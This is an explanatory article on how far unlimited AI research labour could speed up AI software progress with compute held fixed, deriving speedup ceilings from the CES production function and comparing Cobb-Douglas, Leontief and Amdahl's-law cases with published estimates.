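# The maximum speedup of AI research when research labour is unlimited and compute is fixed

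## What does it mean to ask how fast AI research could go with unlimited researchers?

The maximum speedup of AI research is how many times faster than today AI software would improve if research labour were unlimited but AI companies had only the computing power they now use for experiments. The labour would come from AI systems that can do everything a human researcher does at a keyboard, in any number, at any speed and with any amount of talent. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), imagines "trillions of maximally superintelligent AI researchers". Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, start from a million AIs, each better than the best human in the field.

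In this debate, software means nearly everything in an AI system apart from the chips, including the architecture of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, and the scaffolding that lets a model use tools. The speedup is progress per month with the extra researchers divided by progress per month now. It measures only pace, so a field could have a large speedup for a few months and then run out of ideas. Nobody expects an infinite workforce, but the infinite case gives an upper limit. If unlimited labour would multiply the pace by M, no actual workforce could multiply it by more than M on the same chips.

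If M is large, or if there is no such limit, AI systems that improve their own software might make several years of progress in one year without any new hardware. This scenario is called a software intelligence explosion. If M is small, progress stays close to its present pace until someone builds more chips, so governments and the public have more time to react.

### Why research takes both thinking and experiments

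*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work of AI research between two kinds of staff. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, look for bugs and try to make everything run more efficiently. All of this is cognitive labour that an AI system could in principle do.

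Running an experiment takes compute as well as labour. Suppose a researcher thinks that a small change to a network's architecture will make it learn faster. To find out, the researcher trains models with and without the change, usually at several sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Those training runs occupy chips for hours or weeks. A second researcher can improve the experiment's design or spot a flaw in it beforehand, but does not increase the number of chips available to run it.

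Experiments of this kind, together with other exploratory work, take up most of the computing that companies devote to development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. They found that final runs also took a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, roughly 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The OpenAI figure is uncertain because it rests on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, and because the research organisation Epoch AI, which made the estimate, had to guess how many years the company was spreading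 part of the cost over. Still, the final runs would have to cost several times the estimate to make up most of the total.

AI research uses two inputs, labour and compute, and the open question is how far one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the case each way. More thinking can replace some experiments, since careful researchers choose better ones, design them well and learn from small runs what others learn from big ones. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and testing takes compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if a fixed amount of one limits what any amount of the other can achieve. Neither description is obviously right for AI research, and both are surely true to some degree.

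### What "compute fixed" leaves out

AI companies use chips for at least three purposes: to run experiments, to train the models they release, and to run finished models for customers or their own staff (inference). The thought experiment fixes the compute available for experiments, or research compute, and does not specify the other two.

AI researchers themselves run on chips, so fixed compute would ordinarily limit their number. Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI researchers as A·K_inf/c, where K_inf is the compute available for inference, c is the compute it takes to run one AI researcher, and A is the quality of the algorithms. With the chips fixed, the workforce can grow only as better algorithms let the same hardware run more copies. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same set-up, with experiment compute constant and cognitive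 labour proportional to the level of software. Unlimited labour is then a limit that such a process might approach over time, whereas the thought experiment assumes it from the start.

Writers also use "compute bottleneck" to mean different things. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), "compute" means the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and the model leaves out experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute, training compute and data as five separate possible bottlenecks. Only experimental compute sets the ceiling on the speedup discussed here. A shortage of chips to run the AI researchers is a separate problem, because it would limit research labour in practice.

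The question also leaves out time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others. A fixed stock of chips limits how much computation can be done in a month, but that limit does not by itself account for the waiting, or for the months that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for training each new generation of models.

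Holding compute fixed isolates the effect of extra research labour, and M is the most that this labour alone can add. No one is predicting that compute will actually stay fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its budget for the year before. A company that gains both researchers and chips can go faster than M.

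### The CES formula

To get from this picture to a number, one needs a rule that turns amounts of labour and compute into a pace of progress. Most of the debate uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES:

Y = [s·K^ρ + (1 − s)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is research compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is research output per unit of time. All three equal 1 at the baseline, the actual mix of labour and compute against which the speedup is measured. L = 10 means ten times the baseline labour. Y is the speedup, so Y = 3 means progress at three times the baseline pace. When K = L = 1, the bracket is s + (1 − s) = 1, so the formula gives Y = 1 at the baseline. It also has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and compute doubles output. The thought experiment keeps K at 1 and lets L grow without limit.

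In L, more researchers, faster researchers and cleverer researchers all count as more of the same thing. But Ho and Whitfill note that there is very little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones.

The compute share s is the weight on compute, and the weight on labour is 1 − s. At the baseline, one per cent more compute, with labour unchanged, raises output by about s per cent. If s is 0.5, a small percentage increase in compute therefore helps as much as the same percentage increase in labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate the corresponding quantity from budgets, reasoning that in a competitive market the share of research spending that goes to compute should match compute's marginal contribution.

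The other parameter, ρ, governs how easily one input replaces the other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ, by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is easier to interpret. The elasticity is the percentage change in the cost-minimising ratio of the inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, and a company wants to produce the same output at the lowest cost. If σ is 1, the company doubles its ratio of compute to researchers. If σ is 0.7, it raises the ratio by only about 62 per cent (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62), and ends up spending a larger share of its budget on researchers. If σ is zero, it keeps the ratio the same, because no amount of one input makes up for a lack of the other.

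The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, and substitutes when σ is above 1, which makes ρ positive. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. "Constant" in the name means that σ is the same at every ratio of labour to compute, whether a laboratory has a hundred researchers per cluster or a hundred billion. This is a strong assumption, and the answer to a question about unlimited labour depends heavily on it.

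The letters vary from source to source:

| Quantity | Symbol | Davidson | Whitfill and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | K | K | K_res |
| Cognitive labour | L | L | L |
| Weight on compute | s | α | γ |
| Substitution parameter | ρ | ρ | (σ − 1)/σ |
| Output of the formula | Y | Y | F |

Davidson's formula was originally for the whole economy, so α applies to physical capital, which he then interprets as compute. The last row lists two different quantities. Davidson's Y is the pace of software progress, while Whitfill and Wu's F is "effective research effort". In their model, the pace is θ·A^φ·F^λ, where θ is a scaling constant, φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as software improves, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. At today's software quality, a tenfold rise in F gives a tenfold speedup if λ is 1 and a smaller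 one if λ is less than 1.

These concepts come from economics, not the study of AI. John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933 independently introduced the elasticity of substitution, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. The CES function, originally applied to workers and machines, was introduced in a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency". *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), a history based on archival sources, describes how several people discovered the function at about the same time and how quickly it spread through economics.

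### How the argument entered the AI debate

In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which argued that AI would create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. To defend this claim, they had to address the possibility that AI would automate AI research first and start a feedback loop. In this loop, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers. Epoch AI's own earlier work had suggested that, if researcher effort were the only input, such a loop was about as likely as not to sustain itself. Erdil and Barnett replied that research also needs data from experiments, and that if effort and data are complements, the acceleration lasts only until researchers run short of compute for experiments.

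The evidence that thinking and experiments are complements was rather thin, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledged. They observed that, among software domains, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three to four times per year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it cannot show how well extra thinking would replace them. They added that decades of automating researchers' programming had not led to explosive scientific progress. However, that observation covers only the tools available by early 2025, and it concerns the tasks within research more than the balance between thinking and experiments.

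Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity in AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With a value like that, they wrote, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that replacing workers with machines in a factory is very different from replacing experiments with thought in a laboratory, and that the elasticity in AI research might be 1 or higher. They concluded that, without better data, a runaway should be treated as unlikely.

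Davidson's note followed on 4 April 2025. He first put the objection informally, as a sceptic might. The sceptic says that machine learning is empirical, so past a certain point, adding more brilliant systems to code up experiments makes no difference if they all have to share the same chips. The sceptic adds that good ideas get harder to find, so each advance needs more experiments than the last. Davidson then gave an "economist version" using the CES formula, with AI cognitive labour as L, compute as K and the pace of AI software progress as Y. He observed that when ρ is negative, Y cannot pass a certain level however large L becomes. He called this level the "max speed" of AI software progress.

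Davidson's restatement changed the quantity under discussion. Erdil and Barnett had written about how much efficiency would improve before the process stalled, whereas Davidson's number is the maximum speed of improvement. He was not sure where their "less than an order of magnitude" came from, and offered his version as an attempt to reconstruct their reasoning. The change was useful because people who work in AI can judge whether a maximum speed is plausible, while hardly anyone has intuitions about an elasticity of 0.7. The speeds implied by economists' usual estimates mostly seemed implausibly low to Davidson, and he took this as a reason to doubt that those estimates carry over to AI research. Four months later, Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid relying on those estimates by estimating σ from the staff, wages and computing of four AI companies.

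## Why does unlimited labour give only a finite speedup?

Davidson's "max speed" follows from the CES formula with a few lines of algebra, and so does the amount of labour needed to get close to it. When the max speed is high, that amount is enormous.

Suppose an advance in AI takes 12 months. Researchers spend six months thinking and writing code, and then the experiments run for six months. With ten times the labour, the thinking and coding take 0.6 months and the whole advance takes 6.6, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. With unlimited labour, the thinking and coding take no time, but the experiments still take six months, so research here can never go more than twice as fast. In symbols, this is 1/Y = 0.5/K + 0.5/L, the CES formula with ρ = −1 and s = 0.5. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program when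 part of it has to run in sequence.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an example of the same form from AI software. A model needs two algorithms, and its total compute use is the sum of theirs. If AI systems improve only one, each improvement raises overall efficiency by less than the last, and the burst of progress stalls unless the other algorithm starts to improve too.

When ρ lies between −1 and 0, extra thinking finishes its own half of the work sooner and also produces better ideas and designs, which replace some of the experiments. The maximum speedup is therefore greater than 2 but still finite.

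### Deriving the ceiling

In the CES formula, Y = [s·K^ρ + (1 − s)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), compute stays at K = 1, so the first term is just s:

Y = [s + (1 − s)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Now let L grow. When ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by L^|ρ|, where |ρ| is the size of ρ without its minus sign, so it shrinks as L grows. With ρ = −0.4, for example, L^ρ is 0.40 at ten times today's labour, 0.06 at a thousand times and 0.01 at a hundred thousand times. The labour term goes to zero, and the bracket falls from 1 at the baseline towards s. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is negative as well, so a smaller bracket means a larger Y. In the limit

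M = s^(1/ρ)

As L grows without limit, Y approaches its ceiling M but never reaches it, because the labour term stays above zero for any finite L.

Because s is less than 1, the result is easier to read as M = (1/s)^(1/|ρ|). If s is 0.5, the ceiling is 2 raised to the power 1/|ρ|. Replacing ρ by (σ − 1)/σ gives the same thing in terms of the elasticity of substitution:

M = s^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The speedup has a ceiling only if ρ is negative. If ρ were positive, L^ρ would grow without limit as L increased, and so would Y. There is also no ceiling at σ = 1. At σ = 0 the ceiling is 1, which means no speedup.

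If compute is fixed at some other level K, the same steps give a limit of M·K. M is therefore the most research that one unit of compute could yield, as a multiple of what it yields today. This helps in judging whether a ceiling is believable. A ceiling of 5.7 implies that AI companies already get about 18 per cent of the research their experimental compute could yield. For a ceiling of 32 the figure is 3 per cent, and for 1,024 it is 0.1 per cent.

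Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach the same limit for the whole economy, using intelligence and physical production as the two inputs. They borrow the term "effector" from robotics for anything that changes the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but once no waste is left, more intelligence adds nothing. If physical output stays at P while intelligence grows without bound, total output approaches (τP^ρ)^(1/ρ), where τ is the weight on physical production. For AI research, where chips take the place of effectors, setting P to 1 and writing s for τ gives M.

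Readers comparing the formulas may confuse a ceiling on research effort with a ceiling on research speed. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ceiling M applies to effective research effort, and the ceiling on speed is M^λ. If researchers got in one another's way badly enough to make λ equal to 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on effort would mean a ceiling of only 5.7 on speed. Davidson's formula has no such penalty, so the two ceilings are the same.

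The other difference is in the exponent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* proves a limit of the same kind for a laboratory in which AI systems can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. Human labour is fixed and AI labour is unlimited. The maximum output, as a multiple of what the people would produce without AI, is the human-only share of tasks raised to −1/(1 − σ), whereas the exponent in the formula for M is −σ/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.61, the paper's baseline value, and half the tasks left to people, the limit is 5.9 instead of 3.0. The extra factor of 2 arises because people who used to cover every task can now concentrate on half of them, so each remaining task gets twice the effort. Research compute cannot be reallocated in this way in the CES formula for labour and compute, because that formula does not divide research into tasks.

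### Converting σ into a ceiling

With s at 0.5, the ceilings for some common values are as follows.

| ρ | σ | Power of 2 (−1/ρ) | Ceiling M |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.43 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 5 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 1,024 |

Because of rounding, both 5 and 6 can appear as the ceiling for the same elasticity (see the third and fourth rows). Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 2^2.33, or 5.0. Davidson's note for Forethought uses ρ rounded to −0.4, which gives 5.7, and then rounds that to 6, about a fifth higher than the elasticity implies. An error of that size hardly matters to an argument about whether research could go ten or a hundred times faster.

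Rounding ρ causes a larger error in the ceiling as σ gets closer to 1. An elasticity of 0.9 corresponds to a ρ of −0.111 and a ceiling of 512. Rounding that ρ to −0.1 doubles the ceiling to 1,024. Making |ρ| one per cent smaller raises the ceiling M by about ln M per cent, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 1.7 per cent for a ceiling of 5.7 and 6.9 per cent for a ceiling of 1,024.

The same sensitivity limits how precisely we could determine the ceiling by measuring σ. Raising σ from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the ceiling from 5.0 to 5.5, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 512 to about 1,100. Economists seldom know an elasticity to within 0.01, so an estimate near 0.9 would barely constrain the ceiling, even if s were known exactly.

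We can also work backwards from M and s to find ρ and σ, using ρ = ln s/ln M and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If s is 0.5, believing that unlimited labour would make research ten times faster implies a ρ of −0.30 and a σ of 0.77, while believing it would make research a hundred times faster implies a ρ of −0.15 and a σ of 0.87.

### What extra labour adds on the way up

The ceiling does not work like a wall that research runs into at some point. Extra labour simply becomes less and less useful. To measure this, economists use the elasticity of output with respect to an input, which is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. (It is a different thing from the elasticity of substitution, despite the name.) For the CES formula with K = 1, the two elasticities are

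labour: (1 − s)·L^ρ / [s + (1 − s)·L^ρ]

compute: s / [s + (1 − s)·L^ρ]

The labour and compute elasticities always add up to 1, because doubling both inputs doubles output. At the baseline, the labour elasticity is 1 − s and the compute elasticity is s. As L grows, L^ρ goes to zero, so the labour elasticity falls to zero and the compute elasticity rises to 1.

If ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5, both elasticities start at 0.5. After a tenfold increase in labour, a further one per cent of labour adds 0.28 per cent to the pace of research, while a further one per cent of compute adds 0.72 per cent. After a thousandfold increase, these figures are 0.06 and 0.94. In the limit, adding researchers has no effect and the pace of research is proportional to compute, so a company that doubled its chips would double its pace.

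The compute elasticity also equals (Y/M)^|ρ|, so compute becomes the main constraint well before research reaches its maximum speed. With ρ = −0.2, a laboratory running at half its maximum speed would become 0.87 per cent faster with one per cent more compute, but only 0.13 per cent faster with one per cent more labour. Unlimited labour could still double its speed in principle, but adding labour would already be a very inefficient way to raise it.

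In a competitive market, these elasticities are also budget shares. Kording and Marinescu use the same expression for the share of revenue that goes to intelligence in their model. With ρ = −0.4 and a thousand times the labour, a laboratory would spend about 94 per cent of its research budget on compute for experiments, because researchers would be so plentiful that another one would be worth almost nothing.

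### How much labour it takes to get near the ceiling

Suppose a laboratory wants to reach some fraction f of its maximum speed, so that Y = f·M. Raising both sides to the power ρ gives Y^ρ = f^ρ·M^ρ. By the formula for Y, the left side is s + (1 − s)·L^ρ. By the formula for M, M^ρ is s. So

s + (1 − s)·L^ρ = s·f^ρ

Solving for L,

L = [((1 − s)/s)/(f^ρ − 1)]^(1/|ρ|)

With s = 0.5, the ratio (1 − s)/s is 1 and drops out. At half the ceiling, f = 0.5, so with ρ = −0.4, f^ρ is 0.5^(−0.4) ≈ 1.32. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.32, and (1/0.32)^2.5 is about 17, so a laboratory would need about 17 times its present labour to reach half its maximum speed. The last two columns of the table below give the same calculation for other cases. The three columns before them show the speedup from a given amount of labour.

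| ρ | Ceiling | Speedup with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Labour for half the ceiling | Labour for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 9 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 17 | 2,600 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 14,000 | 230 million |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 280 billion | 56 billion billion |

The higher the maximum speedup, the more labour it takes to get close to it. With ρ = −1, research already runs at half its maximum speed, and nine times today's labour would bring it to 90 per cent. With ρ = −0.2, reaching half the maximum speed would take 14,000 times today's labour, and reaching 90 per cent would take 230 million times. For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, that is 230 billion people, nearly 30 times the world's population.

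The speedup rises most slowly near its ceiling, where each halving of the remaining shortfall takes roughly 2^(1/|ρ|) times as much labour. When s is 0.5, this factor equals the ceiling, M, so a laboratory with a ceiling of 5.7 has to multiply its labour about sixfold for each halving, while one with a ceiling of 1,024 has to multiply it about a thousandfold.

Labour here includes speed and talent as well as numbers, so these multiples are not quite as absurd for AI systems as they would be for people. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical automated company with 50 times the workforce of an ordinary one and 50 times as long to work, but the same total amount of computing. That is 2,500 times the labour, even before counting the fact that all its workers are world-class. The automated company would run 5.1 times as fast as the ordinary one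 if ρ is −0.4 (about 90 per cent of the ceiling), 12 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 (under 40 per cent), and 24 times as fast if ρ is −0.1 (about 2 per cent). These speeds differ by less than a factor of five, although the ceilings differ by a factor of 180.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, labour would take about three or four years to grow 17-fold, nine to 14 years to grow 14,000-fold, and 18 to 28 years to grow 230-million-fold. An AI workforce could grow as fast as its software improves, and the paper's highest estimate of software progress is tenfold a year. Even at that rate, the number of AI researchers would take about four years to grow 14,000-fold and more than eight to grow 230-million-fold. Faster research would shorten these times, but not by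 much until the laboratory had already achieved a large part of the possible speedup.

Davidson concludes from this slow approach that the exact value of ρ makes no significant difference within his most likely range for AI research, −0.2 to 0, until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That holds only up to roughly a tenfold increase. At ten times the labour, the speedup is 2.8 if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 if ρ is 0. At a thousand times, the speedups are 10 and 32, enough to fit a year's progress into five weeks and eleven days respectively. At a hundred thousand times, they are 20 and 316. If ρ is −0.2, compute would noticeably hold research back well before the speedup levelled off.

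Diminishing returns within labour would mean that more researchers are needed to approach the maximum speedup, but would not lower the maximum itself. In Kording and Marinescu's model, intelligence grows less than proportionally with the AI capital that produces it, with an exponent of 0.94, an estimate for professional services. The exponent does not affect their limit for total output, because intelligence still grows without bound. But if a laboratory's effective labour were its number of AI researchers raised to the power 0.94, a 14,000-fold increase in labour would take about 25,000 times as many researchers, and a 230-million-fold increase would take about 780 million times as many.

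A higher ceiling can therefore bring a much smaller rise in actual speed. In the baseline calibration of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each doubling of cumulative research effort lets AI take over enough tasks to raise the ceiling on research about 11-fold. The paper notes that actual research output rises by much less, since it gets near the ceiling only if AI labour also becomes abundant. Similarly, revising the estimate of ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 increases M by a factor of 32 but raises the predicted speedup from a thousand times the labour only from 10 to 18.

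### Unlimited compute with today's researchers

The CES formula treats its two inputs alike, so there is a matching ceiling on what compute can do alone. Fix labour at L = 1 and let K grow without bound. With ρ negative, K^ρ goes to zero, the bracket falls towards 1 − s, and the speedup approaches

(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

If s is 0.5, unlimited labour and unlimited compute have the same ceiling. With ρ = −0.4, either one could make research at most 5.7 times faster while the other stays at today's level. With unlimited chips, experiments of any scale would finish at once, but today's researchers would still have to decide what to run and work out what the results meant.

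This second ceiling assumes that a laboratory has a fixed research staff and uses the extra compute only for experiments. Once AI systems can do research, a company could use unlimited chips to run unlimited researchers, and neither input would be fixed.

Recent history provides little evidence about either limit, because research labour and compute have grown together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, not much faster than the laboratories' staff. Observing a ceiling directly would require one input to grow far more than the other.

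Still, the second ceiling makes the first one easier to reason about. Raised to the power ρ, the labour ceiling is s and the compute ceiling is 1 − s, so the two results add up to 1. Guessing both ceilings therefore fixes both parameters, without needing a view about elasticities. For example, if unlimited researchers would make progress 30 times faster and unlimited chips would make it five times faster, then ρ is about −0.29 and the compute share s is about 0.37.

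## What happens in the Cobb-Douglas and Leontief cases?

The CES formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function at σ = 1, where the speedup has no ceiling, and the Leontief function at σ = 0, where extra labour adds nothing. A ceiling of 2, 30 or 1,000 corresponds to a σ between 0 and 1.

### Cobb-Douglas: no ceiling, but slow gains

Putting ρ = 0 straight into the CES formula does not work, because the outer exponent is 1/ρ. Instead, take logarithms and let ρ approach zero:

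ln Y = (1/ρ)·ln[s·K^ρ + (1 − s)·L^ρ]

When ρ is small, K^ρ is about 1 + ρ·ln K, and L^ρ is about 1 + ρ·ln L. The bracket is then about 1 + ρ·[s·ln K + (1 − s)·ln L]. The logarithm of a number close to 1 is roughly the number minus 1, so ρ cancels and leaves

ln Y = s·ln K + (1 − s)·ln L, or Y = K^s·L^(1 − s)

With compute fixed at K = 1, the speedup is L^(1 − s), which grows slowly but without limit as labour increases. If s is 0.5, the speedup is the square root of the increase in labour, so research goes 10 times faster with 100 times the labour and 1,000 times faster with a million times the labour.

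In the Cobb-Douglas case, one per cent more labour raises the pace of research by 1 − s per cent, however much labour the laboratory already has. When ρ is negative, this percentage gain falls towards zero as labour grows, which creates the ceiling.

Several models of AI progress use the Cobb-Douglas form. Forethought assumed ρ = 0 in its report on the software intelligence explosion, though Davidson later said this was probably a bit too high. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasters assume something similar for labour and compute. Kwa also cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour, and 1,000 times the labour makes research about 45 times faster.

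Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give compute a much smaller exponent, 0.20. They inferred it from the share of value added that American research organisations do not spend on staff. With that exponent, 1,000 times the labour would make research about 250 times faster. They compared the model with decades of data on papers, patents and AI benchmarks. Over that period, computing power doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled about every ten.

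That record is compatible with the Cobb-Douglas case, a σ of 1, but also with values somewhat below it. Compute grew much faster than labour, so if the two were complements, each doubling of compute should have helped less than the one before. Papers and patents did fall below the model's predictions in the last decade, as complements would imply, but the AI performance measures showed the opposite pattern. Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI research used a constant fraction of all computing, which they doubt for recent years.

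### Leontief: extra labour adds nothing

At the other extreme, σ goes to zero and ρ goes to minus infinity. Suppose there is more labour than compute, relative to the baseline, so that L is greater than K. Taking K outside the bracket gives

Y = K·[s + (1 − s)·(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because L/K is greater than 1, (L/K)^ρ goes to zero as ρ becomes more and more negative. The bracket goes to s, while its exponent, 1/ρ, goes to zero. Any positive number raised to the power zero is 1, so Y goes to K. If compute were the more plentiful input, the same steps would give L. The limit is therefore

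Y = min(K, L)

In the Leontief case, the speedup does not depend on the compute share s. With K = 1, the speedup stays at 1 for any L above 1, so the maximum speedup is 1.

This result assumes a balanced baseline, where the laboratory has exactly as many researchers as its chips can keep busy. Suppose each advance takes six months of the staff's time and six months of the chips' time, and the staff plan the next project while the chips run the current one. The laboratory then finishes an advance every six months. With twice the staff, each plan would be ready in three months but would then wait three months for the chips. If half the chips had been idle for lack of plans, extra researchers could have doubled the pace before the chips became the limit.

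Taken literally, the Leontief case means that no researcher, however good, could learn more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. That is hard to believe, but the case is useful as a lower limit on the speedup.

### Amdahl's law

At σ = 0.5, or ρ = −1, the CES formula with K = 1 becomes

Y = 1/[s + (1 − s)/L]

and the ceiling is 1/s. This is Amdahl's law, with L as the number of processors and s as the fraction of a program that has to run in sequence. The law goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) that adding processors would bring limited gains. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl put the sequential part of real programs at about 40 per cent of instructions, mostly housekeeping for data. He thought programmers might halve this part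 but were unlikely to cut it to a third, and concluded that the greatest possible speedup was between five and seven.

For AI research, the law describes a laboratory whose staff and chips take turns. If each advance takes six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments, unlimited labour removes the six months when the chips are idle and so doubles the pace to an advance every six months. The laboratory in the Leontief example needs the same thinking and experiments for each advance, and differs only in that its staff and chips work at the same time, so it already worked at that pace.

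A company that keeps its chips busy by running many projects at once has no idle chip time to recover. For unlimited labour to reach a ceiling of 2 by doubling the company's research pace, the extra thinking would have to make each hour of computing more informative.

The same arithmetic applies when the fixed resource is people's time. Kwa considers researchers who spend half their time coding, and assumes that code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researchers could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it, so research would go twice as fast even though σ is zero. A laboratory whose chips are already fully busy has no spare compute to reallocate in this way.

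Kwa tests this limit against a report from Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Fixed proportions would allow at most a doubling. Even if AI-written code is nearly twice as long for the same function, as Kwa allows, output has still risen more than fourfold. So the Leontief case looks wrong for coding and other research work, unless much of the new code has little use. But Kwa's calculation concerns these two kinds of labour, and the elasticity between labour and compute could be quite different.

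Writers often apply Amdahl's law more loosely, to any bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post about a study of AI coding tools, compares the law to a CES model in which the elasticity between AI-generated code and human review is 0.25. Both have a ceiling, but with equal weights it is only 1.26 in the CES model, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law.

In a standard reply to Amdahl's law, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of solving the same problem faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions this reply when it applies the law to teams of AI agents. A laboratory with unlimited researchers could likewise favour projects that need much thought and few experiments. Amdahl's law leaves out this adjustment, while values of σ above 0.5 allow for some of it.

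### Why the step from "infinite" to "finite" misleads

The table of maximum speeds in Davidson's note for Forethought gives 1,024 for ρ = −0.1 and infinity for ρ = 0. At any given amount of labour, however, the speedup changes smoothly as ρ passes through zero, so these entries do not show that compute bottlenecks suddenly disappear at ρ = 0. The following figures are for s = 0.5.

| Labour | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.01 | ρ = −0.2 |
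|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 30 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 90 | 15 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 268 | 20 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 2^100 | 32 |

With ρ = −0.01, the speedup has a ceiling of 2^100, or about 10^30. Reaching half of that would take roughly 10^216 times today's labour, so no laboratory could ever distinguish this case from Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0), which has no ceiling. At 1,000 times today's labour, the speedups in the two cases differ by only 6 per cent.

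The confusion comes from taking two limits in different orders. If L is fixed and ρ goes to zero, the speedup approaches the Cobb-Douglas value, but if ρ is fixed just below zero and L goes to infinity, the speedup approaches a finite ceiling. That ceiling rises without limit as ρ approaches zero, so there is no abrupt change at ρ = 0. It is therefore more useful to ask how fast research would go with an amount of labour that AI systems might actually supply than to ask whether ρ is exactly zero.

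Economists noticed in the 1960s how similar the two functions are. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, discusses a result by the economist Richard Nelson, who showed that CES growth differs from Cobb-Douglas growth only by a small correction when the inputs grow at similar rates. In the notation used here, with K = 1, the approximation is

ln Y ≈ (1 − s)·ln L + ½·ρ·s·(1 − s)·(ln L)²

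The first term is the Cobb-Douglas speedup and the second is the correction. In Nelson's example, American capital grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the labour force between 1947 and 1960. Assuming an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1 changes the predicted growth rate by 0.01 percentage points a year. Nelson concluded that economists gained little from using the CES function over short periods.

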